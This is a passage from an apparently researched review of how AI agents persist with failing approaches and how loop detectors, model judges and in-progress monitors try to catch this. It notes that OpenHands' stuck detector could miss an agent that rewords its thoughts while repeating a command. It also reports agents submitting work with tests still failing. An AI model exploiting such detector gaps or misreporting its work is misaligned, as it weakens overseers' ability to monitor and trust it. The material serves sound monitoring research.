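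It is uncertain how much of this applies to the agents people use. The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, and within each model family the effect was weaker in larger models. Gumaan estimated by extending the trend that the effect would reach zero somewhere between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which model he left out, but he warns against relying on the estimate. The exact repeats came almost entirely from the three SmolLM2 models. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B never produced an exact repeat in the tool-call test, although the failed call still became more likely.

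### The agent relies on its reasoning over the environment

An agent may also trust its own account of the problem over the output, even when it has a clear record of its failures. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this tendency in about 4,000 runs of OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment.

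Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run from 0 to 10 without being told whether the repair had succeeded. It checked whether the agent planned at length without acting, issued several actions without waiting for results, or ended the task without checking. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Models with higher scores solved fewer tasks. For each additional point, the resolve rate was about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among the others.

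However, the score does not measure loops. The judge's instructions include an example of an agent applying the same failed fix three times, with the comment "Stuck in a loop is good." Such a run scores 0 because the agent waits for a result after each attempt. Agents can also get high scores for ending a task early, which is stopping too soon rather than persisting. The part most relevant to persistence covers agents that keep theorising while the same error remains.

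Model size could also explain the pattern across models, since smaller models had higher overthinking scores and would be expected to solve fewer tasks anyway. A comparison within one model is more informative. With low reasoning effort, o1 solved 21.0% of the tasks. Choosing whichever of two runs had the lower overthinking score raised this to 27.3%. The score therefore helps predict success even within one model, although the judge may simply have noticed signs of a bad run.

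The study also doesn't show that more reasoning makes agents ignore their environment. o1's average overthinking score was slightly lower with high reasoning effort than with low effort (2.4 compared with 2.8). When o1 could issue commands through its built-in tool-call format, its score fell to 1.05 and its resolve rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Some of what Cuadron and colleagues call overthinking may therefore come from the format a scaffold requires for actions. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

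Kim and colleagues tried to change how agents reason with two new prompts for the controller, which they tested using Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 bank outages. One prompt required an explicit hypothesis for each type of metric, so that the agent would not look only at processor load. The other described common mistakes, such as accepting the first anomaly as the cause, and told the agent to avoid them.

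Neither prompt meaningfully improved the diagnoses. The prompt that required hypotheses led the agent to consider metrics it had previously ignored, such as memory use, but the agent misread the data about as often as before. With the other prompt, the agent mentioned the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues conclude that misreading is built into the way language models generate text and that prompts cannot fix it. They tested only one model and two prompts, which is not enough to establish this. The prompts' failure is evidence against the idea that the agent only needed a reminder to look further. But the prompts may have failed because the agent could not interpret the data, not because it trusted its reasoning over the evidence.

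More recent agents also go wrong after finding useful evidence. *CTBench* (2026) reports that Codex, running on GPT-5.5, failed to give the exact answer in 66 of 126 diagnosis tasks in simulated telecom networks, and HermesAgent, running on Qwen3.7-Max, failed in 94. A manual review of the failures found that in many cases the agent ran relevant commands and saw useful results but then chose the wrong type of fault, blamed the wrong part of the network or missed one of several causes. Some answers failed only because they broke the required format.

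Wang and colleagues likewise saw agents give too little weight to useful evidence. They also found that agents confused closely related faults. For example, an agent might not distinguish a wrong name for a program image from a failure to look up the address of the server that stores it. That mistake could come from a lack of technical knowledge rather than from commitment to an earlier belief.

### Which explanation fits which form of persistence?

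Missing history and copying from the context could both explain loops. An agent with no record of a failure needs more information about it, while a model that copies a failed command may do better without the exact text. The experiments suggest that which effect is stronger depends on the model. Qwen3-8B looped less when it had its full history, so for that model the benefit of the record seems to have outweighed any added tendency to copy. In Gumaan's much smaller models, a description of the failure without the original call worked better than either the full record or no record.

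Wrong-cause repair best fits the findings of Cheng and colleagues, since their models wrote new solutions that kept the structure of a rejected one. Hidden failures can cause the mistaken diagnosis. The evidence from repair agents is indirect. In the experiment by Zhuang and colleagues described earlier, agents recovered more often when they could return to an earlier point with only a summary of what had failed. That result would fit wrong-cause repair, but the agents also got their earlier files back, which may have helped just as much.

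Agents' tendency to ignore evidence is the least well explained. The overthinking study and the failed prompts are consistent with agents trusting their reasoning too much, but neither rules out that agents can't understand the output. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to show the misread output to the same model in a fresh context, without the earlier diagnosis. If the model then read it correctly, something in the agent's history must have caused the misreading. If it made the same mistake, the agent would need better knowledge of the system or help from another tool, and encouraging it to doubt its diagnosis would probably achieve little.

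## How can persistence be detected in an agent's log?

A short program can find exact repetition in a log by comparing commands and outputs. Finding wrong-cause repair or ignored evidence requires understanding what the output means, so researchers rely on human readers or on model judges, which are language models that label logs according to written definitions. The judges are still unreliable. In one large test of six judges, each found the first mistake in less than a third of the failed coding and terminal runs.

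### A 12-step example

In this invented log, an agent has to make a failing test pass:

```
step 1   read config.toml              -> timeout = 30 ...
step 2   run test                      -> No module named 'examplelib'
step 3   edit config.toml, line 12     -> saved
step 4   run test                      -> No module named 'examplelib'
step 5   edit config.toml, line 12     -> saved
step 6   run test                      -> No module named 'examplelib'
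step 7   run test                      -> No module named 'examplelib'
step 8   run test                      -> No module named 'examplelib'
step 9   run test                      -> No module named 'examplelib'
step 10  pip install examplelib==9.9   -> ERROR: no matching distribution found
step 11  run test                      -> No module named 'examplelib'
step 12  submit
```

The test fails because a library is missing. The agent changes a timeout in the configuration file, which cannot fix this. Running the test at steps 4 and 6 made sense because each run showed whether the previous edit had helped. The runs at steps 7, 8, 9 and 11 were futile because nothing had changed since the previous run (the installation at step 10 failed). An ideal detector would mark those four runs and report that the edits at steps 3 and 5 addressed the wrong cause.

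### Exact rules

The OpenHands scaffold includes a stuck detector, a program that compares the agent's recent steps during a run and can stop it. The detector is on by default. The current OpenHands documentation lists five patterns, and an older version of the OpenHands code shows how the detector checked for each one:

| Pattern | Threshold in the current documentation | What the older code checked |
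|---|---|---|
| Same action, same output | 4 times | The last four actions match, and so do their outputs |
| Same action, errors | 3 times | The last three actions match, and each returned a tool error or the same Python syntax error |
| Monologue | 3 messages | The agent's last three messages are identical, with no tool output between them |
| Two alternating steps | "6+ cycles" | The last six steps alternate between two action-output pairs |
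| Context-window errors | None given | The scaffold has shortened the history at least ten times, with nothing between two of those attempts |

On the example log, the first rule fires at step 9, when the agent gets its fourth identical result in a row. The test runs at steps 2 and 4 don't count towards the four, because the agent edited a file in between.

In the older code, the second rule would not fire at step 8, even though it needs only three repeats. That code treats a shell command that runs and fails as ordinary output with an exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. It applies the rule only to a separate class of tool errors and a few specific Python syntax errors.

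The monologue rule covers an agent that keeps sending the same message instead of acting. The alternating rule would catch an agent that switches between the same bad edit and the same failing test. A search for long streaks of one command would miss this pattern. Six alternating steps make only three rounds, so the documentation's "6+ cycles" may refer to a later, stricter threshold or may use "cycles" loosely to mean steps.

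Context-window errors occur when the history no longer fits in the model's input. The scaffold then shortens the history and tries again, and the last rule flags runs in which the shortening doesn't help. These failures are a fault in the scaffold's memory management and have little to do with persistence.

An exact repeat isn't always the agent's mistake. In the documentation's example, the user asks an agent to run the same `ls` command, which lists files, five times in a row. The detector flags the run after the fourth time, even though the agent is doing what the user asked.

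A detector can also stop a run just before the agent tries a better approach. In the example log, the agent tries to install the missing library at step 10, its first action that addresses the real cause. A detector that ended the run at step 9 would have prevented that attempt.

Other tools use stricter limits. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* describes a rule that fires on the third consecutive call to the same tool with the same arguments, which would be step 8 here. The rule also fires after two rounds of alternation. A lower threshold saves a step or two when the agent is stuck but interrupts more retries that might have worked.

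### What counts as the same action?

The current OpenHands detector compares steps by tool name, action content and the agent's written thought. If an agent runs the same command at steps 7 and 8 but writes "I'll run it again" at the first and "The result may have been cached" at the second, the steps do not match and the rule does not fire. An agent that words its reasoning differently each time could repeat a command indefinitely without triggering the detector.

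Ignoring the thought would fix this problem, and the older code ignored it for one type of edit. But that code compared only the first three lines of the edit command, so two edits that began alike but differed further down could count as the same.

Repetition is also hard to detect when an agent changes the arguments. An agent might run a test, run it again with more detailed output, and then run it using its full path. A detector that compares whole commands would count these as three different actions. Comparing only the command names would reveal the repetition, but would also treat reading three different files as a loop, as the streak count in *SWE-smith* did. A developer can make the detector ignore arguments that cannot affect the result, but has to choose them separately for every tool. It might be safe to ignore the setting for more detailed output, but not a page number.

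Printed times make identical failures look different. Many test programs print how long they took, so the output might end with "failed in 0.41 s" at step 6 and "failed in 0.39 s" at step 7. According to the current OpenHands documentation, the detector ignores timestamps when it compares events but does compare the content of the output. A time printed inside the test result presumably belongs to that content and would prevent a match. Removing times, process numbers and temporary file names before the comparison would solve most of this problem.

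The older code avoided the problem for shell commands by comparing only the command and its exit code. But this causes false alarms when an agent is polling, or repeatedly checking on a slow process:

```
step 20  check build  -> 40% complete (exit code 0)
step 21  check build  -> 55% complete (exit code 0)
step 22  check build  -> 70% complete (exit code 0)
step 23  check build  -> 85% complete (exit code 0)
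```

The build is advancing, but the older rule would report a loop at step 23 if the agent's written thoughts also matched. A rule that compares the printed text would report a loop only if the build command printed just "in progress" each time.

OpenRouter's loop detector, which developers can use in their own agents, lets them change its response for individual tools. A developer can have it only record repeats of a tool known to repeat harmlessly, such as a status check, and block repeats of the others. However, if status checks are exempt from blocking, an agent could keep checking on a process that has died. A tool that waits for a build to finish and reports once would remove the need for polling.

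### Counting rules

A counting rule tallies actions over the whole run, so the repeats don't have to be consecutive. Yu and colleagues count how often the agent takes each action in each state. If *N*(*k*, *a*) is the number of times the agent has already taken action *a* in state *k*, the next such step is a repeat when *N*(*k*, *a*) ≥ 2, so the third execution is the first to count as a repeat.

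The number of repeats depends heavily on what the state includes. If we count actions alone, the example log contains seven test runs, and the last five are repeats. If the state includes the contents of the project's files, each edit creates a new state and restarts the count. Steps 2 and 4 then each have their own state, while steps 6 to 9 and step 11 share one, so only steps 8, 9 and 11 are repeats.

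| Rule | Steps marked | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four identical action-output pairs in a row | Alarm at step 9 | 1 alarm |
| Three identical calls in a row | Alarm at step 8 | 1 alarm |
| Same call and same output at any earlier point | 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 | 6 of 12 |
| Same action, already taken at least twice | 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 | 5 of 12 |
| Same action and file state, already taken at least twice | 8, 9, 11 | 3 of 12 |
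| Futile test runs, judged by reading the log | 7, 8, 9, 11 | 4 of 12 |

Chen and colleagues used the third rule for their loop figures. It marks the two justified tests at steps 4 and 6 because the agent got the same error after each edit. Counting with the file state avoids both false alarms but misses step 7, because the rule allows one retry. This count assumes that the edit at step 5 did not restore the original text. If it had, the test at step 2 would share a state with the later ones, and the rule would mark exactly the four futile runs.

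None of these rules can show that the edits at steps 3 and 5 were aimed at the wrong cause, because a program that compares commands would only identify them as two successful edits.

The state is easy to define in the simulations that Yu and colleagues used. For the household tasks, it includes the agent's location, what it is carrying, which containers are open and which commands are currently available. For the map and cooking tasks, it includes the room description and the agent's inventory. The tally for household tasks also restarts when the agent learns something new, such as an object's location.

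A coding agent's state is harder to define. It includes the project's files, installed libraries, running programs and services on other machines. If the installation at step 10 had succeeded, a state limited to the project's files would not have changed, and the rule would have marked step 11 as a repeat even though the test might now pass. If the state included everything on the computer, the rule would miss real repeats, because a log file that grows with each command would make every state unique.

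In the simulations, a repeated step was a good warning of failure. These figures are for Jev, the model that picks actions without written reasoning, working on its own:

| Tasks | Runs | Runs with a repeated step | Failed, with a repeated step | Failed, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 134 | 44 | 30 | 0 |
| Map (MapReader) | 100 | 64 | 61 | 0 |
| Cooking (TextWorld) | 100 | 51 | 44 | 2 |

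The rule flagged nearly every failed run. It also flagged the household runs that succeeded despite a repeat, so stopping an agent at its first repeat would have prevented some successes. Yu and colleagues use repetition as a signal to ask a stronger model for help, not as proof of failure.

The rule will probably miss many more failures in coding. Jev chooses from a list of allowed commands, so the same action always has the same wording, and nearly all of its failed runs looped until the 100-step limit. Coding agents write their own commands and can fail without repeating any of them, as must have happened in many of the OpenHands runs that Bouzenia and Pradel read.

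### Model judges

A reader of the example log can see the problem by step 3, because the error is about a missing library but the agent edits a timeout. A model judge can also notice this mismatch, but its labels are only useful if it applies the definitions consistently and someone can check its work.

To develop a model judge for outage diagnoses, Riddell and colleagues first read 30 diagnoses without a fixed list of failures and named the problems they found. They then refined the resulting list over seven rounds. In each round, a person and the judge separately labelled 20 new diagnoses, and the researchers used the results to revise the definitions, the examples and the judge's instructions. By the last round, they needed to make only minor changes.

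The final instructions break the judgement into smaller steps and require answers in a fixed format. For each type of failure, the judge must decide whether it is present and explain the decision with evidence from the log. A person can then check a label by reading the cited lines instead of the whole run. The judge can still misread those lines and give the wrong label.

The researchers chose GPT-5 as the judge partly because judges may favour text they wrote themselves, and GPT-5 was not one of the models under test. They later reviewed 30 labelled runs to measure the judge's reliability, but did not use the review to correct any labels.

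Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, relied more on people. Their collection has 2,518 runs: 1,851 from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench and 102 from BixBench, a set of biology data-analysis tasks. Two annotators separately marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Model judges then classified these mistakes.

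| Study | Who found the mistakes | Who assigned the type of failure | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 30 of 3,073 labelled runs |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 drafted, people decided | Claude Opus 4.6 drafted, people decided | Every failed run |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Two Gemini models | The first mistake in every run |

Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake if the agent commits to a decision that changes the state, the decision is wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. The second condition prevents annotators from blaming an agent for something it could not yet have known.

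Annotators can apply even a careful definition differently. In the example log, the edit at step 3 was wrong given the evidence, since the agent had already seen the error. But the edit was easy to undo, so an annotator could argue that it did not lead away from every solution and instead choose step 12, where the agent submitted its work with the test still failing. The annotators agreed fairly well, scoring 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on its location, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

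The two Gemini judges agreed less well about what kind of mistake each one was. They chose from 88 categories in ten families, and their agreement was 0.66 for the family but only 0.30 for the exact category. The researchers therefore draw conclusions only from the families. This seriously limits studies of persistence, because judges may disagree about whether an agent is repeating an action or pursuing a flawed strategy.

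### Finding hidden failures

Reading only the end of a log reveals little, because in 84% of the failed coding and terminal runs the final step was not annotated as a mistake. For example, an agent that has built something in the wrong place can still finish with a valid command.

The agents' own reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. According to the Gemini judges, agents never acknowledged their first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that contained one. When nothing had visibly gone wrong, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on self-detection as directional because the samples were smaller. They also report "persistence" after the first mistake in 72.6% of runs, but they use the word more broadly than this report does, to include issuing new actions or declaring the task finished even if the agent had no evidence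 that it was wrong.

To test whether models could find mistakes without human help, the researchers gave six judges complete runs and asked for the step where each one first went wrong. These are the results for the failed runs:

| Judge | SWE-bench: exact step | SWE-bench: within three steps | Terminal-Bench: exact step | Terminal-Bench: within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
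| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

Exact matches are hard to achieve when runs average about 30 steps, and the reruns by Shen and colleagues showed that human labels are themselves uncertain. Finding the mistake to within three steps would often be good enough for someone trying to interrupt a failing run, but the best judges managed that in only about half of the runs. Newer models have since replaced several of these judges and may do better.

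The researchers conclude that judging whether a run failed at all is much easier, but their results support this only weakly. They use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a judge's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real failures that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 721 Terminal-Bench runs in the test, 541 failed. A judge that labeled every run a failure would have a precision of 75%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 86%. The six real judges had F1 scores between 82% and 88%. On SWE-bench, where about half of the runs failed, labeling every run a failure would give an F1 score of 68%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, at 70%.

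The judges also made different kinds of error. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs, but 39% of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than two-thirds of the failures. Comparing agents' failure rates with a single judge could therefore give very different results depending on the judge.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to label steps as correct or incorrect, using 1,904 annotated coding and terminal runs. Most steps in a run are correct, so a model can appear accurate by approving everything. If *R*c is the share of correct steps that the model labels correct and *R*i is the share of mistakes that it catches, a model that approves everything has *R*c = 1 and *R*i = 0. Averaging the two would give it 0.5 even though it catches no mistakes, so the researchers rewarded the product, *R*c × *R*i, which is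 zero in that case.

On coding and terminal runs kept out of its training, Scout found first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. This suggests that the general-purpose judges did poorly at least partly because they lacked suitable training. Scout could also locate mistakes in the biology tasks, even though its training data included no biology. It also helped choose the best of several completed attempts at a task, but the researchers leave its use during a run to future work.

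### Watching a run in progress

A judge that reads a finished log can identify why a run failed, but too late to save it. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise a failing run early enough to help. They cut 300 failed and 300 successful runs at various points, which gave 2,659 partial logs. Their monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read only the beginning of a run and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in, without being told how it ended.

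The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time. But with only the task's name, it caught just 18.2% of the partial logs that were past lock-in. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. The median lead time was zero, so the typical alarm came only at lock-in. The monitor flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures in advance, depending on the information it was given.

Knowing the requirements helped much more with some failures than with others:

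| Cause of the failure | Caught with the task name only | Caught with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |

Whatever the task, an obstacle in the environment usually shows in the log as repeated errors and attempts to work around them. An ignored requirement may leave no such trace. In the `sudo` run described earlier, the agent configured the shared directory correctly but put it in the wrong place. The task's name mentions only access permissions, so a monitor given only that name would have little reason to flag the location, but it could detect the mismatch if it were also given the required path.

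The improvement from giving a monitor the task's requirements seems to come from comparing the agent's work with what the task asked for. The researchers checked whether the monitor was instead just predicting failure for tasks that looked difficult, and found that its false alarm rate stayed at 2% to 3% on the early parts of successful runs. The requirements are also easy to supply, since the scaffold already has the task's instructions.

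The monitor could have low recall without missing visible persistence, because it was tested on recognising lock-in, which annotators had identified with knowledge of the whole run. In the website run described earlier, the first error came 17 steps after lock-in, and the monitor would have had little evidence to use in between. A test of persistence specifically would need a narrower criterion, such as whether the agent had received evidence against its current approach and continued anyway.

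In everyday use, even a low rate of false alarms can add up. If a monitor checked each successful run ten times, with an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm each time, about 22% of those runs would receive at least one. The true figure would probably be lower, because a monitor that raises no alarm at one step is likely to raise none at the next. Checking only at selected points would also reduce the number of alarms and the cost of monitoring. In the example log, step 4 would be a natural point to check, because the test returned the same error after an edit meant to fix it.

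## How is persistence measured, and can the figures be compared?

Researchers measure persistence in at least six ways, and figures from different studies mostly cannot be compared, because some studies count runs, others count steps, and each defines a repeat differently. Comparisons within one study are safer, but a link between persistence and failure may only show that agents get stuck more often on hard tasks.

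### What the measures count

Different measures give very different figures even for a single run. In the 12-step log from the previous section, the agent edited a timeout twice, ran the same failing test seven times, tried to install the missing library at step 10 and submitted its work with the test still failing.

| Measure | Question | Result for the 12-step log |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs affected | How many runs show the behaviour at all? | 1 of 1 if one exact repeat is enough, 0 of 1 if the rule requires a streak of ten |
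| Share of steps repeated | How much of the work was repetition? | 6 of 12, counting exact repeats |
| Longest repetitive sequence | How long did the agent go without trying another command? | 4 steps |
| Steps after lock-in | How long did the agent continue after its last chance of recovery? | 9 if lock-in is at step 3, 2 if it is at step 10 |
| Share of wasted steps | Which behaviour takes up the steps after lock-in? | All of them, under whichever behaviour the annotator chooses |
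| Response to error signals | Did the agent act on an error while it could still recover? | Yes, if a misdirected edit counts as a response |

The figure also depends on how researchers combine runs. Suppose one run has 100 steps, 80 of them repeats, and another has 10 steps and no repeats. Pooling the steps gives a repeat share of 73%, while averaging the two runs' shares gives 40%. Yu and colleagues pool the steps from failed tasks only, so the longest failures get the most weight.

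Means and medians can differ just as much. The failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied had a median of 27 steps but a mean of 42, because some were extremely long. The median describes a typical failure, but the mean or total is better for estimating cost.

### The published figures

| Study | Figure | Share of what? | Model | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, *SWE-agent* | 51.7% | All runs (at least one rejected edit) | GPT-4 Turbo | Linter |
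| Yang and colleagues, *SWE-smith* | Over 25% | All runs (a streak of at least ten) | SWE-agent-LM-32B | Program comparing base commands |
| Chen and colleagues | 57% | CodeGym runs with summarised history (at least one repeat) | Qwen3-8B | Program comparing call, arguments and output |
| Bouzenia and Pradel | 11.3% | Pairs of consecutive actions in failed RepairAgent runs | GPT-3.5 | Human readers |
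| Zhao and colleagues | 15% | Failed runs (mainly repeating one approach after lock-in) | Seven models from 2025 | People, starting from a model's draft |
| Zhao and colleagues | 29% | Steps after lock-in, for the same behaviour | Seven models from 2025 | People, starting from a model's draft |
| Pandya and colleagues | 36% | All runs (an acknowledged conflict left unresolved) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Model judge |

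In this table, Qwen3-8B's 57% is a share of runs and RepairAgent's 11.3% is a share of action pairs, so the figures are not evidence that Qwen3-8B persists five times as much. If repeats were spread at random, a rate of 11.3% would affect about 99% of 40-step runs, and even a rate of 1.3% would affect about 40%. Real repeats come in clusters, so they affect fewer runs than this. Converting one kind of figure into the other requires the original logs.

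The two figures for repeating one approach, 15% and 29%, come from the same labels on the same runs. They differ only because one is a percentage of runs and the other is a percentage of steps.

The detectors also flag different things, so the rules of Chen and colleagues and those of *SWE-smith* could rank the same models differently even on the same logs.

A result's wording can make it unclear what a percentage is a share of. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), which tests agents on websites, reports a "repetitiveness rate" of 79% for one agent, which means that 21% of its actions were repeats. *Wink* (2026), which tests an intervention for misbehaving coding agents, reports that agents recovered most often from infinite loops, with a figure of 39%. This appears to be the share of the recoveries studied that involved a loop, rather than the share of loops that agents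 escaped.

### Comparing success with and without the behaviour

To find out whether a behaviour goes with failure, researchers compare success rates. Let *p*1 be the chance of success in runs with the behaviour and *p*0 the chance in runs without it:

```
risk difference = p1 - p0
relative risk   = p1 / p0
```

A risk difference of 0 or a relative risk of 1 means that both groups succeed equally often. The two measures can disagree about which of two models has the stronger association, as they do for the failure rates that Chen and colleagues published:

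| Model | *p*1 (with a loop) | *p*0 (without) | Risk difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.32 | -0.17 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.52 | 0.88 | -0.36 | 0.59 |

Loops matter more for Gemini 3.1 Pro by risk difference, but more by relative risk of success for Qwen3-8B, whose success rate falls by over half. The order reverses again with the relative risk of failure, which is 4.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.25 for Qwen3-8B. A study should therefore publish *p*1 and *p*0 themselves.

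The risk difference also has a lower limit. If runs without the behaviour succeed only 9% of the time, it cannot be lower than -0.09, even if every run with the behaviour fails. In the outage diagnoses that Riddell and colleagues studied, success was rare on the online market's faults, so the association there could be strong even if the risk difference is small.

The runs had several kinds of reasoning failure at once, averaging 5.1 kinds per run when agents alternated between reasoning and queries. A comparison of runs with and without anchoring therefore also includes the effects of other failures that tend to occur with it.

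### How hard tasks can create a false link

Suppose that an agent makes 200 attempts, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones, and that it loops mostly on the hard ones:

| Tasks | Looping runs that succeed | Other runs that succeed | Risk difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 10 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | 0 | 1 |
| Hard | 12 of 60 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0 | 1 |
| All | 20 of 70 (29%) | 80 of 130 (62%) | -0.33 | 0.46 |

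Among easy tasks, and also among hard ones, looping runs succeed as often as other runs. In the pooled figures, they succeed less than half as often, because 60 of the 70 looping runs were on hard tasks, compared with 40 of the 130 others. This is an example of confounding, in which task difficulty affects both the chance of a loop and the chance of success and so creates a link between them.

The pooled figure is still useful for prediction. Someone who sees this agent looping has good reason to expect failure, because the task is probably hard. But preventing the loops would not raise the success rate.

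Confounding can also hide the damage that loops do. If a strong agent loops often but succeeds anyway, while a weak agent rarely loops and usually fails, pooling their runs can make loops look harmless or even helpful.

### Do failed runs take longer?

Researchers have tested for this problem most thoroughly with run length, a rough proxy for persistence. An agent that gets stuck usually takes more steps, but so does one that tests its work carefully.

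*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of the coding agents OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on the Verified and Lite subsets of SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer on average in all six comparisons, by between 12.6% (SWE-agent on Lite) and 82.5% (OpenHands on Verified). The researchers suggest that stopping early could save computation on attempts that are going to fail.

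Counting each thought, action and result as a separate step makes these counts look high beside those of other studies. OpenHands averaged 99 such steps in its failed runs on Verified, or roughly 33 turns. This way of counting changes the absolute numbers but has little effect on the percentages.

The averages also don't show how long some successful runs were. SWE-agent's longest successful run on Lite had 537 steps, while its longest failed run had 351. A 351-step limit would have cut off at least one successful run without shortening any failed ones.

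Majgaonkar and colleagues did not control for task difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, did so with 9,374 runs of 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Nearly every agent had attempted all 500 tasks, which allowed two comparisons:

- **Same agent, different tasks.** Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by between 14.0% and 111.9%.
- **Same task, different agents.** On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%).

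The link between length and failure therefore reverses when the task is held constant. (The paper describes the successful runs as 10% longer, but 44.0 is 11% more than 39.6.)

The first comparison is less independent of the earlier study than it seems, because the two teams were probably analysing the same runs. Both took runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and their results for OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet are almost identical, at 82.5% and 82.2%.

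SWE-agent-LM-32B, the trained model from *SWE-smith* that often paged through files until it reached a limit, has the largest gap, 111.9%. In its case, getting stuck probably does explain some of the extra length.

#### What the reversal shows

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that task difficulty produced the original link. Their data give this some support, since every agent took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve. However, as they acknowledge, comparing different agents on the same task introduces another confounder, because the agents differ in ability.

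Suppose a strong agent takes 50 steps when it succeeds and 60 when it fails, while a weak agent takes 20 and 25. Both agents take longer when they fail. But on a task that only the strong agent solves, the successful run has 50 steps and the failed run has 25. Failure is now linked to shorter runs, even though task difficulty played no part in the original link between failure and longer runs.

Among the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks. Claude 3 Opus began editing at once and solved 15.1% of the tasks, the lowest rate of all. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at about step 9 on average, and agents running on that model solved more than 78%.

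The fairest comparison would run the same agent on the same task many times and compare its own successes with its own failures. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, so they could not do this. They could have come closer by estimating both influences together:

```
steps = (effect of the agent) + (effect of the task) + b × (1 if the run failed, otherwise 0)
```

Here *b* is the number of extra steps that go with failure after allowing for both the agent and the task.

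Average step counts depend on which tasks are compared. In *SWE-smith*, SWE-agent-LM-32B averaged 24.9 steps on the tasks it solved, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 29.1 on the tasks it solved. On the tasks that both models solved, the averages were 24.8 and 25.6, so most of the difference came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving harder tasks.

Difficulty is also hard to measure. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that no agent solved, although the correct fix for each changed at most ten lines in one file. Human annotators had estimated that four of the tasks would take less than 15 minutes. A researcher who controlled for difficulty by the size of the fix would have counted all 12 as easy.

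#### Runs of equal length

Run length also doesn't always reveal persistence, because a run that persists on a failing approach can be about as long as one that succeeds. In one pair of SWE-agent runs on the same Django bug, Claude Sonnet 4 took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36. Claude Sonnet 4 made one edit to the source code, tested it repeatedly and succeeded. GPT-4 found the right file, produced 28 syntax errors while editing and never ran the project's tests.

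Training can lengthen runs too. *SWE-Master* (2026) compares two versions of a coding model, one trained on example runs and one trained further by trial and reward. The second version's runs cluster at 120 to 140 turns, near the limit, because it runs more commands and makes more edits. *SWE-Master* reports that longer runs succeed less often with both versions and attributes this to harder tasks. The longer runs after the extra training appear to reflect more testing and debugging, so they are not clear evidence of persistence.

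### Step limits

A limit on steps changes both the length of runs and the share of steps that are repeats. Suppose an agent works normally for 20 steps and then repeats one command until something stops it. The same behavior produces a run that is 50% repetition with a limit of 40 steps, 80% with a limit of 100 steps, and 17% with a detector that stops the run after four repeats.

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* reports a repeated-action rate of 21%, and 19% for an agent that planned the whole task in advance. Both figures could have been much higher if the scaffold did not end a run when an agent repeats an action more than three times on the same page state.

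Limits probably also affected the results of Majgaonkar and colleagues. The longest OpenHands runs had 295 to 297 steps in all four groups (successful and failed runs on both sets of tasks). At three steps per turn, that is about 99 turns, just under the 100-turn limit that Bouzenia and Pradel give for the agent. Without a limit, some of the failed runs would presumably have continued, so the true gap in length may be larger than 82.5%. *SWE-smith* reports that average cost and step counts rise strongly with the limits.

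Leaving out unfinished runs creates a different bias. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs (24%), although they attribute most of these exclusions to technical faults.

### Hindsight and small samples

Measures based on lock-in apply only to failed runs, which limits what they can show about the benefit of stopping. If ten agents each tried the same unpromising approach for 12 steps, and three then succeeded while seven failed, annotators could count the seven agents' steps as waste but would record no lock-in or wasted steps for the other three. A rule that stopped all ten agents would avoid the wasted steps but also lose the three successes.

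A measure that uses only the log up to the current step avoids this problem, because researchers can apply it to successful runs too, as Yu and colleagues did with their repeated-step count.

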